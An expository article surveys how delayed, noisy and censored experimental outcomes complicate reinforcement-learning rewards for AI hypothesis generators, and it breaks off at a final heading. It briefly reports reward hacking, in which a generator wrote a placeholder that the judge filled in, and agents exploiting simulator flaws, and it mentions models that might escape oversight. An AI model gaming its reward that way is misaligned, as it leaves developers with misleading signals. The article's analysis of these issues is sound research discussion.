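# Reward delay and credit assignment from scientific hypothesis to validated result

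## What is the reward problem for scientific ideas?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system makes a choice and receives a number, called the reward, based on what follows. Training then makes similar choices more or less likely. These methods work well on language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost at once. Researchers now apply them to idea generators, AI systems that propose scientific hypotheses or research ideas. Checking a hypothesis requires an experiment, often a series of them, and can take years. The reward problem is how to train an idea generator on whether its ideas turn out to be right when the result comes late and depends on much besides the idea.

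Suppose an idea generator reads the literature on a progressive disease and proposes that blocking a certain protein slows it. Biologists first block the protein in cultured cells. If the cells respond, another group gives a blocking compound to animals with a version of the disease. Eventually a clinical trial compares patients who take the compound with patients who do not. Only the trial tests whether blocking the protein slows the disease in patients, and its finding still needs independent checking before it counts as a validated result. We call this the protein example. An executor is whoever carries out one of these tests (a person, a laboratory, or perhaps another AI agent).

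### Training on the protein example

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent observes part of its environment, takes an action, and may then perceive a reward. Here the agent is the idea generator, the state is the papers, data and question it can observe, and the action is its proposal to block this protein. A language model writes a proposal word by word, so each word could count as an action, but treating the whole proposal as one action is simpler for comparing ideas. The policy assigns a probability to each possible idea in a given state. In practice the policy is the model's weights, and changing them changes the probabilities.

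The simplest reward is 1 if the trial shows that the disease slows and 0 if it does not. The return is the total reward that follows an action, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every time step (here, a year) before it arrives. If a single reward R arrives n years after the idea is proposed, the reward delay is n years and the return is G = γⁿR. With illustrative values of γ = 0.95 and n = 10, a success worth 1 at the end of the trial is worth about 0.60 when the idea is proposed.

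*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over everything the agent does not control, which in the protein example is nearly everything after the proposal.

A return means little until one knows what was normal. If nine in ten proposals about this disease succeeded, one more success would be no reason to change anything. So the learning rule subtracts a baseline, the reward expected on average in that situation, and what remains is the advantage. The whole policy-gradient update then fits on one line:

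θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

- θ is the list of the model's weights, and the arrow means "replace the old value with the new one".
- α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
- s is the state and a is the action, here the proposal to block the protein.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that proposal in that state.
- ∇ log π(a | s) is the gradient, the direction in which to nudge the weights so that this probability rises.
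- G is the return, b is the baseline, and G − b is the advantage.

The update makes the proposal more likely if the trial beats the baseline and less likely if it falls short. Because many ideas share the same weights, it also changes the likelihood of similar proposals, such as those for other proteins in the same pathway. Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares it to supervised learning in which the model's own past actions serve as the labels, each weighted by its result. One can consider applying the method to science because it needs only the result of the trial, not equations linking a proposal to a patient's decline.

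The baseline b can depend on the state but not on the idea chosen. Because the probabilities of all possible ideas add up to one, weighting every idea's update by the same b contributes zero on average, so subtracting b leaves the expected update unchanged. The baseline still matters a lot in practice. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the model learns nothing from a failed idea because its update is multiplied by zero.

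A baseline is easy to get when rewards come quickly. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had their model write four ideas for the same research goal and scored each one with a second model. They then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the spread of the group's scores. Using real outcomes in the protein example would mean running four drug programmes to grade one batch of proposals.

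### Judged promise and outcome reward

Most idea generators are trained without feedback from experiments. Developers reward them for how promising their ideas look when scored with a rubric or by a panel of model judges. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025; ICML 2026), Goel, Hazra and colleagues extracted research goals and ten-item checklists from published papers. A frozen copy of the original model, which could see the checklist, graded each research plan that the model in training wrote. The reward was the fraction of items satisfied, less a penalty for plans that ran too long or broke the format. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. But Goel and colleagues write that the ideal evaluation would be to implement a plan and observe the results, which they did not do. After about 120 training steps,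 the frozen copy's grades kept rising, while those of a stronger grader began to diverge from them.

That divergence matters because training optimizes whatever the score measures. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, rewarded a generator when a model judge decided that the generator's idea matched the abstract of an accepted conference paper. During development, the generator learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which had the abstract in its context, filled in the placeholder itself, compared its own text with the abstract, and rewarded the match. Salimi and colleagues then built a panel of judges that produced no false positives on 177 examples labelled by experts. The panel improved the judging, but a match still only establishes that an idea resembles one that reviewers once accepted.

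In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a generator on critics' comparisons between hypotheses, and they describe the resulting scores as "not the probability that a hypothesis is true". A generator trained this way could become very good at designing careful studies of a protein that has nothing to do with the disease being studied. Kale and colleagues also cite evidence of a gap between how good generated ideas look and how useful they are in practice.

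Here, an outcome reward is a training signal computed from the result of testing an idea. In the language-model literature, including the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), an "outcome-level" reward records whether the final answer is correct, which assumes that the answer can be checked immediately. In the protein example, there is no known answer to check against until the trial provides one.

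Judged promise is still a useful reward. It is inexpensive and immediate, and it can teach a model to include controls and consider rival explanations. Learning by trial and error in the real world would be slow and expensive, and the conference summary of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* points out that some experiments involve human subjects. A half-trained policy should not choose treatments for patients in order to collect its rewards. The case for outcome reward is only that the training signal must at some point depend on whether the protein matters.

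### Late, mixed and indirect outcomes

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each earlier choice contributed to a later outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky in 1961. They write that feedback on most real decisions is noisy and delayed and carries little information about causes, so it is hard to tell a lucky result from one produced by a well-informed choice. Feedback on scientific ideas has all three problems.

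The return G isn't available for the update until the trial's results are in. Developers can wait for those results or use an interim estimate from a value model, a learned predictor of how the idea will turn out.

The outcome also depends on how well the idea is carried out. Suppose the laboratory picks a compound that barely blocks the protein, or the trial enrols patients whose disease is too advanced for anything to help. The return is 0, and the update attributes the failure entirely to the idea. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale version of this problem in software agents that carry out household and shopping tasks. If training passes the final reward back to every step, it can suppress useful steps in failed runs and reinforce useless ones in successful runs. One agent takes all the steps in those tasks, whereas in the protein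 example other people take most of them, and training still adjusts the generator's weights for their mistakes.

Finally, an idea may lead to a valuable result only through later work. Suppose the trial fails, but the laboratory had to invent a sensitive way to measure the protein, and six years later another group uses it to find what really drives the disease. A reward tied to the trial is still 0, and a reward tied to the discovery goes to whoever proposed the last idea in the lineage, the chain or network of earlier ideas on which the discovery rests.

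### Three senses of merit

Even if a trial were quick and perfectly executed, one would still have to decide what to reward. "Merit" can mean that the idea is true, in that blocking the protein does slow the disease in patients, or that it is useful, in that doctors can treat someone with it or other scientists can build on it. An idea can easily be one without the other. The claim about the protein could be true but medically useless because the heart also needs the protein, or false but useful because of the measurement it led to. Kale and colleagues' reward is closer to usefulness than to truth. They sorted papers into five classes by citations per year, with 40 or more a year as the top class, and trained their scoring model to predict the class from the research goal and the idea. They call citations a noisy proxy for uptake, which seems right, since scientists also cite papers to refute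 them.

Merit can also mean that the idea was worth pursuing on the evidence of its day. The philosopher Larry Laudan gave this sense its own name, the "context of pursuit", and separated it from the context of acceptance. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, set out the difference. Acceptance turns on whether the evidence supports treating a theory as true. Pursuit turns on whether the theory deserves more work, and a scientist can answer yes without believing it. Their clearest cases are toy models such as the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists know to be a gross distortion of real magnets and explore anyway. (What acceptance itself involves is an old quarrel between realists and anti-realists, as Lichtenstein (2021) recounts in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*.)

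Duerr and Fischer treat pursuit as an investment under uncertainty, an approach they take from Charles Sanders Peirce. They weigh the value and likelihood of the possible results against the resources needed to get them. By that standard, a risky idea about a protein can be more worth pursuing than a safe idea whose confirmation would change nothing. A failure can also be valuable. For example, physicists expected the search for the Higgs boson to teach them a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. A reward of 1 for a successful trial and 0 for everything else leaves out the value of such failures, so a generator trained on it would learn to undervalue experiments that are informative either way.

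Whether an idea is worth pursuing has to be judged before its success is known, so later success cannot be the criterion. *What Should We Do in Science?* gives the reason that a new line of research cannot have much success until someone has decided to develop it. The generator also has to choose using the evidence available at the time, so the most it can learn from outcomes is which kinds of idea tend to succeed given that kind of evidence.

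### When a good bet loses

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that on present evidence the protein idea has a one in five chance of succeeding, while the average proposal about the disease has a one in twenty chance. Without discounting, the baseline is 0.05. Proposing the idea was a good bet because it was four times as likely to succeed as the average proposal. Yet four times out of five it fails, the advantage is −0.05, and the update makes similar proposals rarer. One time in five it succeeds, and the advantage is +0.95. The average advantage is 0.2 × 0.95 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15, which is the gap between the idea's chance of success and the baseline. The average update therefore correctly favors such proposals, even though most individual updates discourage them.

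*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that REINFORCE is unbiased, but that its estimates often vary so much that learning is slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this variance as the central difficulty of policy gradients. In the illustration, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4, against an average advantage of 0.15. A baseline does not remove this part of the noise, because it comes from chance in the trial itself. Reducing the standard error of the average to half the advantage takes about 28 independent ideas of the same quality, each with its own trial, whereas a model practising mathematics can make 28 attempts with very little compute.

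If experts overrate a whole class of proteins, a consistent judge who shares their opinion will reward the mistake every time, whereas failed trials will gradually correct it, even though individual outcomes are noisy. But this works only if the other sources of error cancel out. If laboratories botch tests of unfamiliar ideas more often than tests of familiar ones, more trials will only bias the generator further against unfamiliar ideas.

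## How long do hypotheses wait for a test?

Reward delay ranges from less than a millisecond to several centuries. The test itself is often only a small part of the delay. Before it can start, someone has to take up the idea, and sometimes someone has to invent the instrument. Afterwards, other groups need to check the result.

### When a computer can run the test

Most machine learning experiments are computer programs, so a small one can finish within hours, although training a large model can take months. Checking a mathematical proof can be even faster if the author writes it in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer can then verify every step.

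Checking a proof used to be much slower. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, and Hales and his collaborators did not finish a version that a computer could check until 2014. Checking is also fast only once a proof exists. Johannes Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611, so an idea generator that proposed it then without a proof would have received its reward almost four centuries later.

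Simulations can give almost immediate feedback on a design. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) collects 520 design tasks from 14 scientific domains and pairs each domain with a simulator or predictor. Most of these return a score in well under a second. The slowest, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein's binding pocket, takes a few seconds. When van Dijk and Vrkic used the scores as rewards to train a small language model, its success rate on the binding task rose from 42% to 59%.

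In the protein example, such a simulator could help find a compound that binds to the protein, but it could not show that blocking the protein slows the disease. Its answer about binding may also be wrong. Van Dijk and Vrkic's simulator of quantum circuits is mathematically exact, but the binding simulator solves a simplified model, and the program that scores how the body handles a drug relies on correlations in past data. They warn that a model can learn to exploit the errors in predictors based on such correlations.

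### Drug development

For drugs, the measured wait depends heavily on the starting point. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2014. They fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of publications about each drug's biological target over time, which worked for 102 of the drugs. The median time to approval was 36 years from the point where growth in publications accelerated most sharply, but 8 years (range 4 to 20) from the first clinical trial.

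The 36-year figure probably overstates the reward delay for an idea like the one in the protein example, because research on a protein can take off long before anyone proposes a drug against it. McNamee and colleagues cite an earlier study that measured from the publication identifying the target or the first promising compound, and found a median of 22 years for first-of-their-kind drugs. McNamee and colleagues also found that drugs spent an average of 11.5 years in trials if the trials began while research on the target was still growing exponentially, compared with 8.5 years for the others. If that pattern holds, ideas about unfamiliar targets will have the longest delays.

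Other figures for the clinical stage are broadly similar:

- For drugs against rare diseases approved between 2020 and 2023, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives a median of 7.2 years from the first trial to the application for approval.
- The trade group BIO puts the average at 10.5 years from Phase I, the first stage of human trials, to approval.
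- *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers only nine companies, but it also measures the time before the trials. The median was 7.9 years from Phase I to approval and 13.5 years from the company's first financing.

These delays are all for successes, and failures can take longer. For multiple sclerosis drugs, *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* gives a median of 9 years from the first animal study to approval and 11 years to clinical failure, though the samples are small. Failure is also much more common than success. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance that a drug entering Phase I will win approval at 6.7%. A generator that proposed drugs would therefore receive mostly rewards of zero, and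 in a field like multiple sclerosis these would tend to arrive later than the rewards for success.

### Physics and astronomy

Physicists and astronomers have sometimes waited far longer for a direct test.

| Idea | Proposed | Direct test | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unseen planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus | 1846 | Astronomers see Neptune, 1846 | Under 4 months |
| Moving clocks run slow | 1905 | Measurements on fast-moving atoms, 1938 | 33 years |
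| The Higgs boson exists | 1964 | Large Hadron Collider, 2012 | 48 years |
| Gravitational waves exist | 1916 | LIGO detectors, 2015 | 99 years |
| The Earth orbits the Sun | 1543 (Copernicus) | Measurement of stellar parallax, 1838 | 295 years |

Most of the wait to detect the Higgs boson and gravitational waves was for an instrument. The Large Hadron Collider began its main physics programme in 2010, and experiments there detected the Higgs boson about two years later. The LIGO detectors picked up a gravitational wave, a signal lasting a fraction of a second, within weeks of restarting after a major upgrade. Nobody in 1916 could have estimated the reward delay for gravitational waves from the idea alone, because the test depended on lasers and electronics that did not exist.

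The wait also depends on what counts as a test. In the 1970s, astronomers found a pair of neutron stars whose orbit was shrinking at the rate expected if they were losing energy to gravitational waves. Someone who accepted that indirect evidence would have assigned the reward more than thirty years before the waves were detected directly in 2015.

### Theories accepted before they were tested

One argument made in 2026 against relying on verifiable rewards in science is that the most important theories, such as heliocentrism (the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun), were checked only decades or centuries later, and that individual experiments often settled less than textbooks suggest. A verifiable reward is one that a reliable procedure, such as a proof checker or a software test, can compute. The argument is a response to some people's expectation that AI will improve as quickly at science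 as it has at mathematics and programming, because experiments check hypotheses.

Aristarchus of Samos proposed heliocentrism in the third century BC. If he was right, nearby stars should have appeared to shift against distant ones as the Earth moved, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see the shift because the stars are so far away. Friedrich Bessel first measured it convincingly in 1838, about two thousand years later, when astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves.

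The gap between theory and evidence is a little smaller than those dates imply. While looking for parallax, James Bradley discovered a different shift in starlight, called aberration, which results from the Earth's motion. He announced it in 1729. That was still 186 years after Copernicus published his theory, and most astronomers had already accepted the theory by then.

Predictive accuracy would have been a poor reward in 1543, when Copernicus published his Sun-centred model. The model was no more accurate overall than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been refining for centuries, and it wasn't clearly simpler either. In 1610, Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. That ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Much of the case for heliocentrism came later,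 when Isaac Newton explained the planets' orbits, falling objects and the tides with a single theory of gravity.

Special relativity has a similar history. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Michelson went on believing in the ether, and Hendrik Lorentz developed an ether theory that fitted the result, although people often describe the experiment as having refuted the ether. Most physicists had adopted Einstein's interpretation well before 1938, when an experiment first showed directly that moving clocks run slow.

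Scientists can sometimes recognise a better theory before a decisive test, using judgement that nobody has written down as a procedure, let alone as a reward. Those who make this argument conclude that AI scientists would have to pursue many rival research programmes for decades, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

Theories as large as heliocentrism seem to wait a long time for a test, but most scientific hypotheses are much smaller. Chemists can often learn within days whether a catalyst works, and an astronomer found Neptune almost as soon as he looked where it was predicted to be. A hypothesis generator trained on thousands of results like these could be very useful even if it never produced a new theory of gravity.

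However, some quick tests depend on a lot of slow earlier work. AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure in minutes because its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Quick tests also tend to answer narrower questions. In the protein example, the cultured cells might respond within days, but a generator rewarded for that response would learn to propose ideas that work in cultured cells, whether or not they work elsewhere.

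### Does AI shorten the wait?

One of the best-documented cases is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue and the scientific literature, with a protein called TNIK coming first. A second program then generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones.

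The main dates are:

- **February 2021:** Insilico announces the compound it will take towards human trials.
- **November 2021:** The first healthy volunteer takes the drug.
- **2025:** Researchers publish the results of a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.
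- **September 2026:** The first patient in the Phase III trial takes the drug. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks.
- **2029 or 2030:** The drug could win approval. In a statement released by Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial's lead investigator estimates three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions".

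Ren and colleagues report that it took roughly 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing the compound. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years. On those figures, AI saved one and a half to three and a half years in proposing the drug. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the company's own researchers.

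Testing shows no sign of a similar saving. If the lead investigator is right, rentosertib will have taken about eight or nine years from its first human trial to approval. The average in McNamee and colleagues' sample, without generative AI, was 9.4 years. The Phase III trial has to be long because it measures how quickly patients lose lung capacity over a year.

Treatments for some diseases can be tested faster. The main trials of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, measured its effect after 16 weeks. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug as designed with AI. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027, so zasocitinib may well reach patients before rentosertib does. But it acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, a drug already on the market, so its approval would be evidence that AI can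 help design a molecule but little evidence about whether AI can choose a target.

Automated laboratories can shorten testing when the underlying process is quick. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment on making a protein outside living cells. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, robots in Ginkgo's laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of producing the protein by 40%. The robots saved time by preparing and measuring thousands of mixtures in parallel, although each reaction still took hours.

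Running more tests at once gives a generator more outcomes to learn from, but no single outcome arrives much sooner. Choosing better ideas doesn't shorten the wait much either. If AI doubled the 6.7% success rate for new drugs, developers would need to test seven or eight candidates for each approval instead of about fifteen, but each successful candidate would still spend years in trials.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this problem to get worse. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), they argue that if generating a hypothesis costs almost nothing while testing one costs as much as before, automatically generated hypotheses will pile up untested. They point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite advances in computational drug design. Trials also need volunteers, whose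 number is limited. If AI gets better at finding treatments for narrow groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from. AI also "cannot accelerate biological time". A treatment for a chronic disease takes years to evaluate, and a test of a drought-resistant crop has to wait for the growing season.

An AI system might try to avoid experiments by searching existing data or running simulations. Tomašev and colleagues think both are useful for discarding weak ideas but can't replace experiments. Health records show what happened under past conditions, but they can't establish what caused it without further assumptions. Simulations are approximations, and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws to earn a reward without solving the problem.

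Their argument allows for faster testing in some fields. They note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and that Lean has removed much of the work of checking results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Even there, they say, recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large and expensive deployment of AI agents. They expect AI to accelerate science unevenly, starting with fields where a computer can check the answer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reaches a similar view by assuming that AI surpasses people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. The main constraints would then include physical evidence, validation, trust in the results, and the authority to act on them.

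### When to close the books

Developers can't wait indefinitely for results, so any reward scheme needs a rule for ideas that are still unresolved when the data are collected. Statisticians call these outcomes censored. If developers count every unresolved idea as a failure, the generator will learn to avoid fields where testing is slow. If they leave these ideas out of the data, it will learn only from ideas that resolve quickly. If they keep assigning them favorable interim estimates, it can earn reward by proposing ideas that nobody will ever be able to test.

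A deadline avoids that last problem but misclassifies some good ideas. With a deadline of eight years from the first trial, about half of the successful drugs in McNamee and colleagues' sample would have counted as failures.

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote that he thought scientists test research programmes rather than isolated hypotheses. A programme's supporters hold its core ideas fixed and adjust other assumptions when a prediction fails. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. He asked for leniency toward young programmes because they can take decades to make a successful new prediction.

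A good adjustment to a theory and a bad one can look the same at the time. Urbain Le Verrier protected Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune. In 1859, he proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, but supporters could always say it was too small or too close to the Sun to see. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

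It can also be right to persist with a hypothesis that the evidence seems to contradict. In 1815, William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious counterexample. Prout's followers suggested that the samples were impure, or that the true unit was half a hydrogen atom, but better measurements gave 35.46, which is not a multiple of one half either. About a century after Prout's proposal, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. A reward based on the best chemistry of 1880 would have penalised Prout's hypothesis even though it was close to the truth.

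Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, a scientist who sticks with a degenerating programme never breaks a rule, because the programme might always recover later. If Lakatos did set a limit, one could ask why scientists shouldn't wait a little longer. Lakatos replied that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as he admits its poor record, but that journals may refuse his papers and funders may refuse him money.

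Feyerabend was right that no deadline can settle whether an idea is false. Like Lakatos's funders, developers who train a generator still have to act on the evidence they have, but they can decide what to reinforce without declaring an idea refuted. A reasonable rule would be to set a review date for each idea when the generator proposes it, based on the usual wait in that field. On that date the developers would assign a provisional reward, which they would correct in later training if a result arrived. The date would still be somewhat arbitrary, but an idea about gravitational waves would not have the same deadline as one about catalysts.

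### Fast and slow questions in AI research

Some questions in AI research can be tested much faster than others. An AI system can find out within hours whether a change in training raises a small model's score on a benchmark. Some questions in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, may take much longer. One is whether a model that behaves well in every test will still behave well once it has a real opportunity to escape oversight. The answer may come only after people have relied on the model for a long time, and even years of good behavior would not fully settle it. If Tomašev and colleagues are right that fields where results can be checked quickly will advance first, training on results could make AI systems good at capability research before it makes them good at this kind of alignment research.

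Capability research also has slow questions, since an improvement in a small model can disappear in a large one, and some alignment problems have measurable targets. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability this training recovered. An AI agent can try a new method for closing this gap and get a score the same day. Anthropic has since used AI agents for alignment research with measurable targets.

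So at least part of alignment research can provide quick outcome rewards. But researchers can compute the score only because they already know the correct answers to the tasks. A high score does not show whether the method would also work on tasks where no human knows the answer.

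## What does the wait do to learning?

With a review date, developers know when to score an idea, but they still have to decide how to use a score that arrives years late and what to do about ideas that have no score. These difficulties involve at least five different problems, though people often call them all "sparse" or "delayed" reward, as if the two words meant the same thing. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

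### Delay and the problems confused with it

An exam that takes ten years to mark is a case of pure delay, because the answers fully determine the mark and the mark is accurate. Pignatelli and colleagues call this delayed reinforcement, meaning that the learner's actions during the wait have little effect on the outcome. Many learning methods handle it badly because they give most credit to whatever happened shortly before the reward. Developers of an idea generator can avoid that mistake by recording which proposal each trial tested. But they will still have few results to learn from at any one time, and those results will be for old proposals.

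A long chain of decisions is a different problem from a long wait. A chess game can finish within an hour, but it contains dozens of moves, and it is hard to tell from the result which ones mattered. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks. They define a task's horizon as the number of decisions it takes, regardless of how long they take. Across the papers, a single reward at the end became less informative as the horizon grew, and researchers responded by scoring individual steps. In the protein example, the generator makes one decision, so its horizon is one even if the trial takes a decade. The laboratory has a much longer horizon because it makes many more decisions.

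Rewards can also be rare. A combination lock shows immediately whether an attempt worked, but almost every attempt fails. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses rare rewards with delayed ones, although delayed rewards can be frequent. Drug development has both problems, and getting its results overnight would not turn its many failures into successes.

Noise can make a good decision turn out badly even when the result comes at once, as when a poker player makes the best play and loses. Censoring means that some results haven't arrived yet, such as exam marks still in the post. Ignoring or guessing the missing results can introduce a systematic error that, unlike noise, more data won't remove.

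### Should an idea generator discount?

With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a success counts as 0.81 after 2 years and 0.35 after 10. Even if the two discoveries are equally important, the generator receives 2.3 times as much reward for the quicker one. The prediction of gravitational waves would have received about 0.00003 after its 99-year wait.

Discounting delayed rewards can reverse the ranking of two ideas. Suppose a slow idea has a 40% chance of succeeding after 10 years and a quick idea has a 20% chance of succeeding after 2 years. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the expected return is 0.14 for the slow idea and 0.16 for the quick one. Training would therefore push the generator towards the quick idea, even though it is half as likely to succeed.

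Discounting makes sense here because an earlier discovery is worth more. Patients would rather have a treatment in 2 years than in 10, and some would not live to see the later one. A slow result may also no longer matter when it arrives, because another group has found a better treatment or the funding has run out. Many reinforcement-learning problems also need a discount because rewards keep arriving forever and their sum could be infinite, but that reason doesn't apply here because each idea earns one reward.

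But a discount factor of 0.9 is implausible for these benefits, because it amounts to an interest rate of about 11% a year. The UK Treasury has long discounted the benefits of public projects at 3.5%, which would leave a success after 10 years worth 0.71. The date of a result may also be a poor guide to when people benefit. If doctors can already prescribe a cheap drug for another disease, patients could benefit soon after a trial, whereas a quick result in basic biology could take decades to help anyone.

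It seems better not to discount delayed rewards when the aim is to teach a generator which ideas are right. Developers who also care about speed can subtract an explicit penalty for laboratory time or add a bonus for an early benefit, and can then see how much each consideration contributes. A discount factor combines a discovery's importance, its urgency and the slowness of its test in one number. It would also make the generator avoid slow fields regardless of the merit of the ideas in them.

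### Learning while results are pending

Theorists have used bandit problems to study how much delay itself hinders learning, setting aside any discounting of later rewards. In each round of a bandit problem, a learner chooses one option from a fixed set and sees only that option's reward. For developers, the options could be kinds of idea, such as "block a protein" and "repair a gene".

The usual measure of cost is regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by choosing the single best option every time:

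R(n) = maxᵢ Σₜ rₜ(i) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Here n is the number of rounds, rₜ(i) is the reward that option i would have given in round t, and aₜ is the option the learner chose in that round. In a stochastic problem, each option gives rewards with fixed probabilities. In an adversarial problem, the rewards can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent designed to mislead the learner.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to the regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones. Their stochastic bound is:

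E[R(n)] ≤ E[R₀(n)] + Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Gᵢ]

- R₀(n) is the regret of the same learner without delay.
- Δᵢ is the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of option i.
- Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i that are outstanding at any one time.

The penalty is only additive because any two results for the same option are interchangeable. The learner keeps a queue of results for each option. If it needs a result and the queue is empty, it keeps choosing that option until one arrives, and loses only the reward from those extra choices. Suppose a generator proposes 100 ideas a year of one of two kinds, every result takes 8 years, and the worse kind succeeds 10 percentage points less often. At most 800 results are outstanding at any time, so the delay loses at most 80 successes, however long the programme runs.

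In the adversarial case, results are not interchangeable because the rewards may differ from round to round. Joulani and colleagues therefore run several copies of the learner, and each copy waits for its last result before it chooses again. With 99 results outstanding, there are 100 copies, each learning from about 1% of the rounds. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it typically does, the delay multiplies the regret bound by √100, or 10.

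Later work reduced this penalty. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour, 2016) was the first to characterise the best achievable regret for adversarial bandits with delay. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is √(n(K + d)) for n rounds, K options and a delay of d rounds. With 10 options and a delay of 99 rounds, the factor by which delay multiplies the regret bound falls from 10 to about 3.3.

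The stochastic result would be very reassuring if science were a stochastic bandit, but it breaks several of the theorem's assumptions:

- **Fixed odds.** Nobody can discover the same thing twice, and the easiest ideas in a field tend to go first. A new instrument can also make a hopeless kind of idea promising. Science isn't out to mislead the learner either, so the truth probably lies between the two cases.
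- **A fixed set of options.** A generator proposes mostly new ideas. The theorem applies only if developers sort these into a limited number of kinds and treat the ideas within each kind as alike.
- **Results that always arrive.** The bound is useful only if the number of outstanding results stays limited, and some ideas never get a test.
- **Delays that do not depend on outcomes.** Joulani and colleagues allow one option to be slower than another, but successes and failures of the same option must take equally long.

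The bound also describes a long run, but in the illustration the generator learns nothing from outcomes for the first eight years. Joulani and colleagues had no matching lower bounds for bandits, so they could not show that the penalties were unavoidable.

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, dropped the assumption that delays are unrelated to outcomes, partly with clinical trials in mind, where some side effects take longer than others to appear. When delays are independent of outcomes, the extra regret in their bound depends on the median delay, because the first half of the results is a fair sample of the rest. When successes and failures take different times to arrive, the extra regret depends on how long a fraction 1 − Δ/4 of the results takes to arrive, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option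 and another. For ideas that succeed 40% and 20% of the time, Δ is 0.2 and the fraction is 95%. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, so a learner that can't assume early results are representative may have to wait for nearly all of them.

### Rewards for retired models

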